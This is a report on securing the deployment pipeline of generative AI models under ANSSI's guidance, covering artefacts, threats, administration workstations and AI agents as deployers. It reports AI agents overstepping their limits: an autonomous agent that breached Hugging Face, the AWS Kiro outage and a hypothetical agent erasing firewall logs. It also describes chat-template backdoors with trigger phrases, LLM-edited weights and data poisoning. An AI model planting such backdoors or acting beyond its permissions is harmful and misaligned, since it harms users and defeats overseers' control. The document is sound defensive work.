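# Securing the deployment pipeline of generative AI models through dedicated workstations and secure administration

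## How a trained model reaches production and where it can be tampered with

A generative AI model is a neural network that produces text, images or computer code in response to a request. Training sets its weights, the numbers that, with the network's structure, make up the model. When training ends, the weights are files on a storage system, and those of a large model can total hundreds of gigabytes. Before anyone can use the model, people and automated tools copy those files, test them, combine them with other software and load them onto servers. The deployment pipeline is the set of tools and steps that take a trained model from the training environment into production.

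Someone typing a question into a chatbot cannot check that the model answering is the one its developer tested, and an attacker who controls a single step of the deployment pipeline can alter what every user receives. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, applies an older discipline, the secure administration of computer systems, to this problem. In *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), it advises organisations to run the pipeline from a separate administration system and from dedicated workstations. Judging that advice requires knowing what the pipeline carries and who has access to it at each step.

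### Three phases and the people in them

ANSSI divides the life of a generative AI system into three phases, which repeat each time the organisation retrains the model. In the training phase, a team builds the model from selected data. In the deployment phase, it integrates the trained model with other software and tests the result. In the production phase, users send queries to the system.

*Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), by the French industry bodies Campus Cyber and Hub France IA, matches people to these phases. Data scientists train the model in a development environment, and customers use the finished system in production. In between, data scientists and IT administrators share a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous deployment) environment, which automates building, testing and releasing software. This overlap deserves attention because data scientists, who routinely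 download datasets, libraries and experimental models from the internet, also work on the systems that release models to production.

ANSSI therefore wants the three environments kept apart, with separate networks, servers, storage and accounts. Campus Cyber's *Guide d’implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d’IA générative* (2026) reports that all its contributors had trouble separating storage physically, and that the price of GPUs, the processors that do a model's arithmetic, made separate servers for each phase impossible within a corporate group. The usual fallback is logical separation, in which software keeps the environments apart on shared hardware. ANSSI accepts this as a minimum for storage.

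### From the end of training to the GPU server

Once a company has trained a language model to answer its customers, the first step toward production is to export it. The training program has saved the weights at intervals, and an engineer picks the best version and converts it into a format that serving software can read. Many teams also quantize the model at this point, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory.

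Export is also the earliest point at which the team can hash or sign the finished files. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. A signer computes a digital signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. An attacker who can write to the page or database that lists a hash can replace the file and the hash together, but would also need the secret key to forge a signature.

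The company then uploads the files to a model registry, which stores approved versions for later stages to fetch. Some registries are internal, and others are public hubs, the largest being Hugging Face. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the team that trains a foundation model generally does not deploy it, and that nothing on a public hub indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its creators intended during training.

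The model is then tested. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the routine at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which starts with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, followed by spot checks by engineers and a first release to small "canary" groups. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists consultation with internal and external experts as one source for its risk assessments. ANSSI recommends a security audit before release and tests of the quality of the answers. Some of this testing may run on an outside company's service, which sends the results back into the pipeline.

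A CI/CD runner, the machine or temporary process that carries out the pipeline's automated jobs, usually does the packaging. It fetches the serving code and its libraries, then builds a container image, which bundles a program with everything required to run it. The runner needs access tokens for the registry and sometimes for production, so anyone who controls the runner has the same access.

A manager or engineer then reviews the test results and approves the release. The approver normally identifies the release by its version name, and the approval protects users only if the servers receive the same files that the testers examined. After approval, a release tool changes the production configuration so that the servers fetch the new version, often for a small share of traffic at first.

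Finally, the serving software loads the model into GPU memory. *Integration with Hugging Face*, by the developers of the open-source serving program vLLM, describes this step. vLLM reads a configuration file to determine which network structure to build, then loads the tokenizer and the weights. If neither vLLM nor Hugging Face's own library recognises the model type, the configuration can point to a program file in the model's repository. Importing that file can run arbitrary code on the server, so vLLM imports it only if the operator has turned on the "trust remote code" option. Some weight formats carry a similar risk.

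According to the same documentation, an operator can start vLLM with the name of a public model instead of a local path. vLLM then checks its cache and, if the files aren't there, downloads them from the hub. One command on a GPU server can therefore bypass the internal registry, the tests and the approval.

### What travels with the weights

An artefact is any file that the pipeline moves or produces, including the weights. The table shows the usual arrangement of rights, though in a small organisation one person may hold most of them.

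| Artefact | What it does | Who can usually change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Determine, with the network's structure, what the model produces | The training team; anyone with write access to the registry or the servers' storage |
| Model configuration | Tells the serving software which network to build | Data scientists; anyone who repackages the model |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbered units (tokens) that the model processes, and back again | The training team; anyone who repackages the model |
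| Chat template | Arranges instructions and messages into the single sequence that the model expects | The training team; anyone who repackages the model |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of the user's message | Product teams, often without a new release of the model |
| Serving code and settings | Run the model, choose each next token and route requests | Infrastructure engineers; outside maintainers of the libraries |
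| Container image | Bundles the serving code with its libraries | The runner that builds it; whoever supplies the image on which it builds |
| Secrets (passwords, keys, access tokens) | Open the registry, the servers and connected services | Administrators; a process that can read a secret can also use it |

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model's chat template, a small program that runs on every request, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. In GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. The researchers added fewer than ten lines to the template. If the latest user message contained a trigger phrase, the altered template put a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, before the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, its output was identical to the original's. Across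 eighteen models from seven families, the trigger reduced average factual accuracy from 90% to 15% and made the models insert web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the researchers measured no loss of quality. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face.

This attack leaves the weights unchanged, so a hash of the weights alone would still match. A hash of the whole file would differ, but a recipient can detect this only by comparing it with a trustworthy hash of the same file, and often there is none. Fogel and colleagues note that the original developers typically publish full-precision weights and leave the quantized versions to volunteers. The G7 group's voluntary list of what an inventory of AI components should contain includes a hash for each model, which may cover the weights, the model file or other related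 artefacts. An organisation that records only a hash of the weights leaves its templates unprotected.

System prompts and serving code can change a model's behaviour just as effectively, and the best-documented cases are accidents. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction reduced the quality of the code the tool wrote, and the company withdrew it four days later. It was one of three product changes behind six weeks of complaints, none of which changed the weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

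In August 2025 Anthropic had a comparable problem in its serving software. A misconfiguration on one type of server occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in answers to English questions. A separate routing error sent some requests for one model to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of them at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Nobody was trying to hide these faults, whereas a saboteur could alter the same settings to cause faults only for certain customers or questions, which would produce far fewer complaints to investigate.

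### ANSSI's attack scenarios

ANSSI illustrates the risks to a generative AI system with six scenarios, two of which concern the move from training to production. In one, an attacker gains access to the development environment and inserts a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. According to ANSSI, the attacker could do this by changing the model's parameters directly or by changing the configuration of a technical component.

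Changing a model's parameters once required further training or a purpose-built optimisation method. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), researchers gave a general-purpose language model the weights of a target network and a plain-language description of the behaviour they wanted. It returned edited weights, which the researchers then tested separately for the backdoor and for normal performance. The method required no task-specific data and no trial runs of the target, and changing very few parameters could be enough to create a backdoor. Someone with write access to the weights therefore now needs much less expertise to tamper with them.

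If an attacker edits the weights after the team has hashed and signed them, the next check will fail. But if the edit comes earlier, the team will sign the altered model, and it will pass every later check. This is one reason ANSSI wants the development environment managed to the same level of security as production.

In ANSSI's other deployment scenario, an attacker takes over an external service that tests models before release and sends a misleading or malicious result to the integration chain. A misleading result might be a pass for a model that should have failed, and a pipeline that releases automatically on a pass would then deploy it. The attacker doesn't need to touch the model to do this. A malicious result might be a report crafted to exploit a flaw in the program that reads it, which would give the attacker a foothold inside the pipeline. An attacker could also combine the two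 scenarios by using a false pass to get a backdoored model released.

### Six threats

These scenarios, together with the list of artefacts, yield six distinct threats.

1. A malicious file from outside. The organisation downloads a model, dataset or template that runs hostile code when software opens it, or that carries hidden instructions.
2. An artefact replaced in storage or transit. The original was sound, but an attacker swaps or edits it in the registry, on a server's disk or on the network between them.
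3. A poisoned dependency or build tool. The attacker corrupts a library or program that the pipeline uses, and the pipeline itself builds the hostile code into the product.
4. Stolen administrator credentials or a compromised workstation. The attacker acts with an administrator's rights, and the systems at the other end see an authorised person at work.
5. An insider's unapproved change. Someone with legitimate access alters a prompt, a setting or the weights without the agreement of anyone else.
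6. A model already backdoored in training. The harmful behaviour is part of the weights before the pipeline receives them.

Real intrusions combine several of these threats. In July 2026 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software to run code on one of its machines (threat 1). The intruder then collected cloud and cluster credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal clusters (threat 4). The intruder was an autonomous AI agent system, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI later said its own models had driven it. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. If any of the stolen credentials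 had allowed the intruder to overwrite models, the obvious next step would have been to replace them (threat 2) on a platform that supplies files to a great many other pipelines.

Deployment controls cannot by themselves detect a model that was backdoored in training. They verify that the model in production is the one that left training and that the right people approved it. A backdoored model can pass these checks, with a matching hash and a valid signature, because there was never a clean version to compare it against. Testing before release may help, but it will miss a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase unless a tester happens to use that phrase.

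It is uncertain how likely attackers are to manipulate a generative model's training data. ANSSI knew of no such incident, according to *L’IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), a threat summary from CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency response team. The summary also cites an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute indicating that 250 malicious documents could be enough to poison a model, however large its training set. ANSSI suggests that organisations using a model from an untrusted supplier audit the model itself or keep it out of critical applications.

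## ANSSI's rule for deploying generative AI systems

In R22, the recommendation on the deployment pipeline among the 35 in its April 2024 guide, ANSSI recommends that organisations deploy generative AI systems from an administration system, in line with its older guide to secure administration. An administration system is a separate set of workstations, tool servers, directories and networks that administrators use only to install, delete, change or view a system's configuration where this can affect its operation or security.

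The text just before R22 goes further than R22 itself, which only recommends. ANSSI writes there that deployment must rest on a secure environment, for example one built on robust CI/CD chains, and that staff must run those chains from an administration system and from "dedicated, robust administrator workstations". The French original prevails over the English translation, so it is the version to consult for exact wording. R22 is advice with no legal force of its own, and ANSSI wants an organisation's administrators or security managers to validate the recommendations before anyone applies them.

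### Why running the pipeline counts as administration

In *DevSecOps* (2024), a one-page sheet on building security into software development and release, ANSSI recommends that organisations treat whatever the production CI/CD does as an administration action and dedicate an administration workstation to it. Releasing a model may not feel like administration to an engineer, who often just approves a change and lets the CI/CD tools do the rest, without logging in to a production server.

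The point follows from the definition, though ANSSI doesn't argue it there. The pipeline needs administrator rights to release a model, because it installs files on production servers and changes their configuration. Anyone who can send commands to the pipeline can use those rights, whatever their job title. If a data scientist sends the commands from the laptop they use for email, an attacker who takes over that laptop with a malicious attachment can release a different model, and the servers will accept it as a normal release.

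Besides the workstation, ANSSI's sheet lists measures for the production CI/CD. ANSSI wants it to have only the rights it needs, generate access tokens on demand, and be logged and supervised. A stolen token is much less useful to an attacker if it expires after one job than if it sits in a settings file and works for a year.

Development and production should have separate CI/CD infrastructures, neither directly exposed to the internet. Each environment should also have its own secrets manager, which stores passwords and keys. If the same runner handled both data scientists' experiments and releases, malicious code in a downloaded library could read the token that grants access to production.

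ANSSI also advises organisations to destroy and rebuild their CI/CD infrastructure regularly and to keep no persistent data on it. Rebuilding a runner removes any hidden program an intruder has installed on it. This works only if the organisation rebuilds from clean sources, because an attacker who has altered the image or script that defines the runner will regain access after every rebuild. Logs also have to be stored elsewhere, or the rebuild will erase the evidence of the intrusion.

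The remaining measures deal with the code that passes through the pipeline. Developers should use multi-factor authentication to open repositories and to sign their changes, and the pipeline should verify the signatures on the version tags of artefacts. Teams should use few dependencies, and evaluate and patch them before deployment. They should also continuously scan source code and logs for leaked passwords and keys.

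### The rules around R22

R22 concerns where people deploy from. An administrator on a perfectly secure workstation can still release a model that somebody altered earlier, so R22 depends on other recommendations in the ANSSI guide that cover what happens before and after the release.

R5 extends the practices on the DevSecOps sheet to all three phases of the system's life, including training. Like the sheet, it calls for automated security tests that read the source code (static analysis) and run it (dynamic analysis). It also calls for secure programming languages, including for the scripts that fine-tune, deploy and maintain the model. Securing these scripts matters because data scientists often write them quickly for their own use, but the scripts later run with high privileges.

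Under R10, an organisation must define its privileged operations and require approval before anyone starts one. Staff must carry them out with dedicated accounts, from a dedicated administration workstation, with as few rights as possible and with temporary authentication tokens. ANSSI gives four examples of privileged operations: retraining the model, modifying datasets, connecting the system to a new application and changing its hosting. It does not list edits to the system prompt, although such edits made Claude Code write worse code in April 2026. R10 also does not specify who should give approval, or require that it be someone other than the person asking. An organisation that uses only ANSSI's four examples will leave prompts, chat templates and serving settings outside the approval process.

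R10 also requires development to be as secure as production, and R12 requires the three environments to be kept separate. ANSSI justifies R12 by the risk of lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one system to reach the next, and adds that different groups of people usually have access to each environment. R12 also covers accounts and secrets, because separate networks do little to stop someone who has stolen the password of a data scientist with an account in all three environments.

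Under R21, nobody should retrain a model directly in production. ANSSI wants organisations to avoid continuous learning from user input as far as possible, since a malicious user could poison the model by talking to it. Retraining should happen offline on selected and tested data, whether monthly, on demand or when performance falls below a threshold. The new model should then go through all three phases again.

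R21 also makes R20 much easier to apply. Under R20, organisations should protect the integrity of the trained model's files and check them regularly for alterations. If the model kept learning in production, its weights would keep changing, and a changed file would not indicate a problem. With retraining confined to its own environment, any difference between the production files and the approved ones is either a mistake or an attack. ANSSI extends R20 to every file the system needs to work properly, including scripts and programs, so a team that follows it would also check chat templates and configuration files. ANSSI does not prescribe a method. Its advice on file formats, R6, covers model files that can run code when loaded, a danger that an integrity check alone does not remove.

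In R23, ANSSI calls for security tests before deployment. These can include ordinary penetration tests of the web servers and databases, analysis of the system's own code, automated tests for weaknesses specific to AI models, and manual attacks by auditors. ANSSI wants specialised teams trained in AI systems to do this work. Retraining a model starts the cycle again, so on a strict reading, a company that retrains every month would need a security audit every month. Automated tests can be run that often, but few organisations could pay for monthly manual audits. A realistic arrangement would be to run the automated tests on every release and bring in the auditors after large changes, although some releases would then get less scrutiny.

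### How companies put the rules into practice

Campus Cyber's 2026 implementation guide proposes measures for each of ANSSI's recommendations. For some, it also offers a weaker fallback for organisations that can't manage the full measure. The working group behind the guide included people from BNP Paribas, Airbus, EDF, Renault and La Poste, as well as security consultancies.

| ANSSI's rule | Campus Cyber's main measures | Fallback offered |
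| --- | --- | --- |
| R9: no automatic critical actions by AI | List the critical actions, find those that AI systems already perform, add human approval | Validation by a high-level committee |
| R10: privileged access | Identify components, people and privileged operations; assign rights; test emergency access; review rights periodically | None |
| R12: separate environments | Separate accounts and secrets; segmented networks with disposable jump hosts | Logical separation of storage; noise added to sensitive data; GPU time in the cloud |
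| R16: GPUs reserved for the AI system | Dedicated GPUs for each use case, depending on confidentiality | Virtual separation, or sharing among models of equal confidentiality |
| R20: integrity of files | Strict access rights, monitoring, tools that block changes to files | None |
| R21: no retraining in production | Retraining elsewhere, with human validation before every release | None |
| R22: secure deployment pipeline | The organisation's standard release process; separate and regularly rebuilt CI/CD | None |
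| R28: isolation of the AI system | Dedicated servers, separated physically if possible | Containers, with the model in its own virtual machine behind an API gateway |

The group adds little to R22 itself. It tells organisations to include the AI pipeline in their standard process for releasing software, and refers them to ANSSI's administration guide and DevSecOps sheet for the rest. This is sensible advice for a large company, which often already has an administration system and only needs to stop its AI team from bypassing it. But a start-up whose engineers release everything from their own laptops has no such process, and the group doesn't suggest an intermediate step. The measures for R10 are more detailed, and include sending logs to the security operations centre, the team that watches for intrusions. They don't mention the dedicated workstation, for which the group again refers organisations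 to ANSSI's administration guide.

In the group members' organisations, roles are unrestricted in experimental environments, but using business data there is forbidden. Development, pre-production and production have conventional roles and tight limits on who can become an administrator. Data scientists can therefore experiment without full production controls, and the ban on business data limits what an intruder could steal. The ban doesn't stop a promising but compromised model from moving out of the experimental environment. To prevent that, Campus Cyber relies on organisations to evaluate every proof of concept properly before putting it into production.

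#### The cost of GPUs

The group's most serious objection is to R12, on the grounds that GPUs cost too much for each phase to have its own servers. All its contributors had difficulty getting access to GPUs inside their organisations. The group gives no prices, so outsiders can't check at what point separate servers become too expensive. But the contributors work for some of the largest companies in France, and smaller organisations are unlikely to afford this more easily.

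ANSSI's R16 allows several AI models to share GPUs if they have the same level of sensitivity and the same security requirements. If virtual machines share the hardware, the hypervisor that runs them should serve only the AI system, or at least use a hardware filter that restricts each machine's access to the GPU's memory.

The fallbacks for shared servers are weaker than they look in a table. The Campus Cyber group proposes differential privacy as a way to keep a minimum of confidentiality. This technique adds controlled noise to a dataset so that outsiders can learn less about any individual record, but it doesn't stop an attacker from moving from the training environment into production on a shared machine and overwriting the weights. Renting GPU time in the cloud gives each phase its own machines, but the organisation then depends on the provider to keep its customers isolated from one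 another.

The objection is weaker against R22 than against R12. Quantizing and testing a large model require GPUs, but an administration workstation, a secrets manager and most CI/CD jobs don't. A company that has to train and serve its models on the same GPU servers can still give each phase its own accounts, secrets and network, and release models only from its administration system. This would stop an attacker who has stolen a data scientist's password from using the pipeline. The company would still be exposed to an attacker who can break out of a virtual machine on a shared server, but that generally takes more skill.

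### Support from other countries

In February 2025, at the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris, ANSSI published the risk analysis *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025). Nineteen agencies from 18 other countries co-signed it, including Germany's BSI, the United Kingdom's NCSC and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, India, Singapore and South Korea, but no American agency did. The French version, *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), lists five French public bodies as contributors, including the data-protection authority CNIL and the research institute Inria.

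The checklist in the appendix repeats much of the 2024 guide. It advises organisations to apply secure administration recommendations to AI systems, use multi-factor authentication for all administration tasks, follow DevSecOps principles in every phase and verify model files before loading them. It doesn't mention a dedicated workstation or a separate administration system. The co-signatories therefore endorsed the principle behind R22, but the checklist doesn't show that they support the particular design ANSSI recommends. The checklist is also less strict about automation. R9 requires organisations to configure their AI systems so that they cannot execute critical actions automatically, whereas the joint text advises organisations to "limit" such use.

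### AI agents as deployers

R9 has become the most contested of these rules. Its examples of critical actions include banking transactions and publishing content, as well as reconfiguring network components, creating privileged users and deploying virtual machines. ANSSI wants a human to judge before anything irreversible happens because most language models can answer the same query differently each time and sometimes invent things. The guide covers the use of generative AI to summarise documents, retrieve information, answer questions as a chatbot and write source code. It was not written to cover AI agents that fix a bug, test the fix and put it into production by themselves.

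R9 doesn't explicitly mention model releases. But if the production CI/CD performs administration actions, so does an agent that triggers a release, and releasing a model that thousands of customers use is almost certainly critical. Other recommendations restrict the agent further. Under R27, organisations should limit or prohibit automated actions when an AI system acts on inputs they don't control, such as emails or web pages. R30 prohibits automatically committing AI-written code to a repository, and under R31, organisations should avoid using AI to write whole blocks of code for cryptography, access rights or the processing of sensitive data.

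Many companies already exceed these limits. Laplanche (2026), in *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, cites an estimate by the software company Sonar that 42% of code is AI-generated or written with significant AI help. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports on an August survey of organisations with autonomous agents. In it, 56% of respondents either allowed certain production changes based on automated checks alone or were preparing to do so within a year. R9 forbids this whenever the change is critical. The share was 75% in July, but such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered, and the question combined current practice with plans.

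The argument for letting agents deploy is mostly about volume. Laplanche, who works for a software vendor and so has an interest in the matter, argues that having a human approve every decision does not scale, and that agents should go through the same pipeline and checks as people. The argument has some merit, because a reviewer who has to approve two hundred changes a day will soon approve them without reading, leaving the organisation with a record of oversight that hardly took place. An agent can also work with narrower rights than a human administrator, who tends to accumulate access over the years.

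A well-known example for the case against is an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. In December 2025, AWS engineers used an internal coding agent called Kiro with broader permissions than they intended, and about 13 hours of downtime followed, according to TechRadar's *AI agents can only be trusted as Junior Engineers*. Amazon attributed the outage to human misconfiguration and said that Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it acts. SocietyByte's *Co-working with LLMs* (2026) lists agents' ability to change production systems without human validation as one cause. The two explanations are compatible, since a wrong setting can let an agent act without validation. An approval rule therefore depends on the agent's permissions, because if the agent's account can change production directly, no technical control enforces the approval.

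An agent can also do harm while following instructions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a hypothetical agent with broad write access that installs security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. Outsiders could trick a deployment agent in the same way, since it reads error messages, library documentation and bug reports that they may have written. *IA & cybersécurité*, by France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, warns that AI systems also introduce code vulnerabilities that other AI systems may not detect in time. The council accepts that agents have proved useful in DevSecOps, but thinks that giving up human expertise entirely now would guarantee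 failures.

The Australian guidance takes a position close to R9 but gives more detail on how to apply it. Organisations should start by using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and extend their autonomy in stages as evaluations justify it. High-impact actions need prior human approval, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions those are. Each agent should have its own identity, receive credentials for a privileged action only when it needs them, and be unable to change its own privileges or write to the logs.

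ANSSI maintained its view in *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, a later paper with Germany's BSI, which again recommends limited access rights and human supervision of critical decisions. In June 2026, ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page still listed the 2024 guide among its technical guidance and listed no separate guide on agents. Campus Cyber's implementation guide explicitly excludes agents, but two of its measures apply to them reasonably well: organisations should treat generative AI systems as privileged users, and any model they use to review code should be different from the one that wrote it.

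R9 prohibits automatic execution, but an agent may still prepare a release by writing the change, running the tests and assembling the files. A person then starts the deployment from the administration system. This also fits the isolation that ANSSI wants, because the agent would stay outside that system and have no production credentials. Many agents depend on a model hosted by an outside company, which they couldn't reach from an administration system without internet access. With this separation, a setting like the one at AWS could not by itself have given the agent control of production.

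Requiring human approval slows releases, and its protection depends on how well the approver checks each change. An approver who relies on the agent's own summary is trusting the agent, so the approver needs independent test results and a way to confirm that the files about to go live are the ones that passed. To keep the number of approvals manageable, an organisation could let agents release low-risk changes on their own, such as a correction to an internal help page, and require human approval only for changes to weights, prompts, serving code and access rights. The approver's computer is an obvious target, because an attacker who controls it can approve a release in that person's name.

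## The dedicated administration workstation

ANSSI's rules for the computer used to approve or start a release come from its guide to secure administration, which R22 refers to. Version 3 of the guide appeared in French in 2021. Its workstation rules are almost identical to those in version 2, translated into English as *Recommendations to secure administration of IT systems* (2018), so they are older than today's generative models.

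Securing the workstation comes first because, according to ANSSI, the most common compromise begins with malware on an administrator's machine or on another machine where the administrator has logged in with privileged rights. The malware can arrive through a web page, a malicious email attachment or a USB stick. Once it runs in the administrator's session, it can record keystrokes, receive commands from an attacker's server or spread to other machines. It can also copy password hashes, the scrambled forms of passwords that a computer keeps in memory. Some login systems accept the hash as proof of identity, so the attacker can log in to other machines without learning the password, a technique called pass-the-hash.

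Pass-the-hash attacks are one reason the security of the other machines administrators log in to also matters. An IT administrator who logs in to a data scientist's infected laptop to repair a GPU driver may leave behind a password hash that an attacker can use, even if the administrator's own workstation is clean.

ANSSI gives no figures for its claim, which dates from 2018 at the latest, and attackers have other ways in. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, for instance, started on a data-processing machine, so clean workstations would not have prevented that first step. But the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit started on a developer's computer.

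Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* points out that an attacker who controls a device can impersonate its user. Once the engineer has entered the password and passed the multi-factor check, malware on the workstation can send its own commands through the open session.

### Three designs in falling order of security

Administrators need a secure environment to run their tools, but they also need email, documents and the web. ANSSI describes three ways to provide both.

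The safest option, R9, is to use two physical computers. The engineer releases models from the administration workstation and does everything else on an office computer. Malware on the office computer shares no processor, memory or keyboard with the administration workstation, and can reach it only through a file that someone carries across or a network connection that the organisation has left open.

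R9-, the next best option, puts both environments on one machine and separates them with virtualisation or containers. ANSSI accepts this only if an evaluation has shown that the separation is trustworthy, and warns that without one the design can give a false sense of security. Elsewhere in the guide, ANSSI assumes that two virtual environments on the same hardware are not separate enough, and R9- is an explicit exception.

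ANSSI also prefers that the operating system manage the separation, rather than an application the user has installed. An engineer might install virtual machine software on an office laptop and do administration work inside the virtual machine. Malware that takes over the laptop can then read the virtual machine's memory and watch its screen, because the laptop's own system runs underneath it. If the administration system runs underneath instead and the office environment is in the virtual machine, malware in the office environment has to break out of the virtual machine before it can reach the administration system.

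In R9--, the weakest design, the engineer works on an administration machine all day and opens a remote office desktop from it for email and browsing. The program that displays the remote desktop is the weak point, because an attacker who takes over the office server can send it malformed data to try to exploit a flaw.

ANSSI attaches conditions to R9--. A firewall must filter the remote connection, and each side must check logins against its own directory of accounts, so that a stolen office password doesn't give access to the administration machine. The organisation must turn off advanced copy and paste, screen sharing, network sharing and the forwarding of USB devices and printers. It should also have a procedure for cutting the connection in a crisis.

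Even with these conditions, ANSSI advises against R9-- for critical infrastructure such as hypervisors and directories. Its 2018 text doesn't mention model pipelines, but a release tool that can replace the model for every customer arguably belongs in the same category. A company that takes this view would have to choose R9 or R9-.

### Why the reverse connection is forbidden

ANSSI prohibits engineers from using an office computer to connect to an administration machine. This setup can still be attacked even though the administration machine is locked down and only its screen image is sent to the office computer.

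1. The engineer opens a malicious attachment on the office computer, and malware starts running.
2. The engineer connects to the administration machine. The malware records the keystrokes and takes screenshots, which give the attacker the machine's address and the password.
3. The attacker repeats the connection and logs in to the administration machine.
4. From there, the attacker opens the release tools and uses them to change the production servers.

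A one-time code would make the third step harder, but the attacker could wait until the engineer has logged in and then type into the open window.

Under R9--, malware in the remote office desktop can capture only what the engineer does in that desktop, and it must exploit a software flaw to get beyond it. In the forbidden arrangement, every keystroke and screen image of the administration session passes through the infected computer, so the attacker needs no further flaw after the first infection.

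### The hardening rules

Whichever design an organisation chooses, ANSSI applies the same rules to the workstation.

| Rule | What it requires | Attack step it blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R8 | The organisation, or a provider it appoints, manages the workstation; no personal devices | Getting in through a machine that already carries malware |
| R10 | No internet access, web browsing or internet email | Delivering malware online, and sending it orders afterwards |
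| R11 | A locked-down operating system with unnecessary services off, incoming connections blocked and updates on | Breaking in from another machine through an exposed or outdated service |
| R12 | No local administrator rights for the people who use the workstation | Turning a first foothold into control of the whole machine |
| R13 | Only approved software that is useful for administration | Getting an administrator to run a booby-trapped tool |
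| R14 | Full encryption of every disk and removable drive | Reading passwords and configurations from a lost or stolen machine |

R8 also has a physical side, as ANSSI warns that someone could tamper with the hardware before delivery or while it is unattended. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Privileged Access Workstations; Part 3* (2026), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, goes further. It requires new devices from a trusted supply chain and forbids converting existing ones, so a company could not wipe and reuse a data scientist's old laptop. The organisation must also build the system in isolation, and it cannot use the first device for administration until all the restrictions are in place.

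Under R10, ANSSI wants web traffic and email kept off the workstation even if they pass through a secure gateway, because a filter can miss an attack. Security updates arrive through relay servers, and other files through an exchange gateway. But R10 covers only the workstation. An administrator could still use the workstation to make a GPU server download an unapproved model from a public hub, so the server's own network has to block that download.

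R12 inconveniences administrators less than they may expect. ANSSI observes that they do most of their work in a web browser, a thin client or a command line, which generally don't need special rights on the local machine. Withholding those rights makes it much harder for malware to read password hashes from memory or switch off the security software, and it prevents an administrator from weakening the machine by mistake. Microsoft's deployment instructions make a similar division, creating one group for the people who use secure workstations and another for those who administer them. But malware can misuse an open session on the release tool without local administrator rights, so R12 is only useful alongside the rules that keep malware out.

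Under R13, ANSSI wants the organisation to keep a list of useful tools and to check each one before distributing it inside the administration system. This rule conflicts most with the habits of AI teams. Installing a Python package can run its code immediately, and one AI library may bring in dozens of others. The checks can include a virus scan, a trial run in an isolated environment, verification of the digital signature and a review of the file's origin. The signature check may still miss a malicious version if an attacker has taken over the supplier's build system and used it to sign that version.

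The encryption in R14 matters most for laptops, for which ANSSI considers it indispensable. It protects a machine that is switched off, but it does not stop a thief who takes an unlocked laptop or malware running in the user's session.

### What isolation on a single machine requires

ANSSI's *Sécurisation du poste de travail multi-environnements (non classifiés)* (2026), a guide for companies that make multi-environment workstations, explains what trustworthy separation means. Organisations that wanted R9- had little detail on this for years. ANSSI still recommends physical separation as the most secure option, but accepts that cost, mobility, ergonomics and environmental impact can justify using fewer machines. The guide's examples of environments that could share a computer include office work, administration and software development, the three that an engineer on an AI team would need.

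The administration guide allows containers for R9-, but the newer guide assumes a full virtual machine for each environment. Containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, so one flaw in it can expose all of them. Each virtual machine has its own kernel and depends on a much smaller shared layer that is easier to audit. Two environments of equal sensitivity still need separate virtual machines, since a person entitled to use one may not be entitled to use the other.

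An attacker who controls the base system underneath the virtual machines controls everything above it, so ANSSI requires the base system to meet the standards of the most sensitive environment it hosts. Cryptographic checks must detect any change to its startup files and programs, even one made by someone with full privileges or physical access. The machine's memory must be encrypted, and the base system must protect against attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit processor design to read other programs' data.

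Each virtual machine also has its own emulated devices, such as a disk and network card, isolated from those of the others. ANSSI forbids network traffic between environments inside the workstation. Two environments can't use the same USB device at once, and data that one environment writes to a USB stick must be unreadable from the others. The user must always be able to see which environment they are working in, for instance from a coloured bar that the virtual machines can't alter. Otherwise, malware in the office environment could imitate the administration login screen and collect the password.

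A manufacturer may add a one-way file transfer between two named environments. The user selects a file in the first environment and confirms the transfer in a separate window that neither environment controls. The base system then logs the file's name and hash, along with the time and direction of the transfer. An engineer could use this to move a reviewed configuration file from the development environment to the administration environment, and the logged hash would later identify the exact file transferred. The transfer can include a virus scan, but the scan might not detect a harmful model setting.

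Local GPUs are a problem for this design because a virtual machine often needs the physical device to make useful use of a GPU, and ANSSI prefers emulated devices. It allows a physical device only if the manufacturer configures it securely and demonstrates that it does no harm. An AI team would find it simpler to run models on remote GPU servers and use the workstation's development environment only to connect to them.

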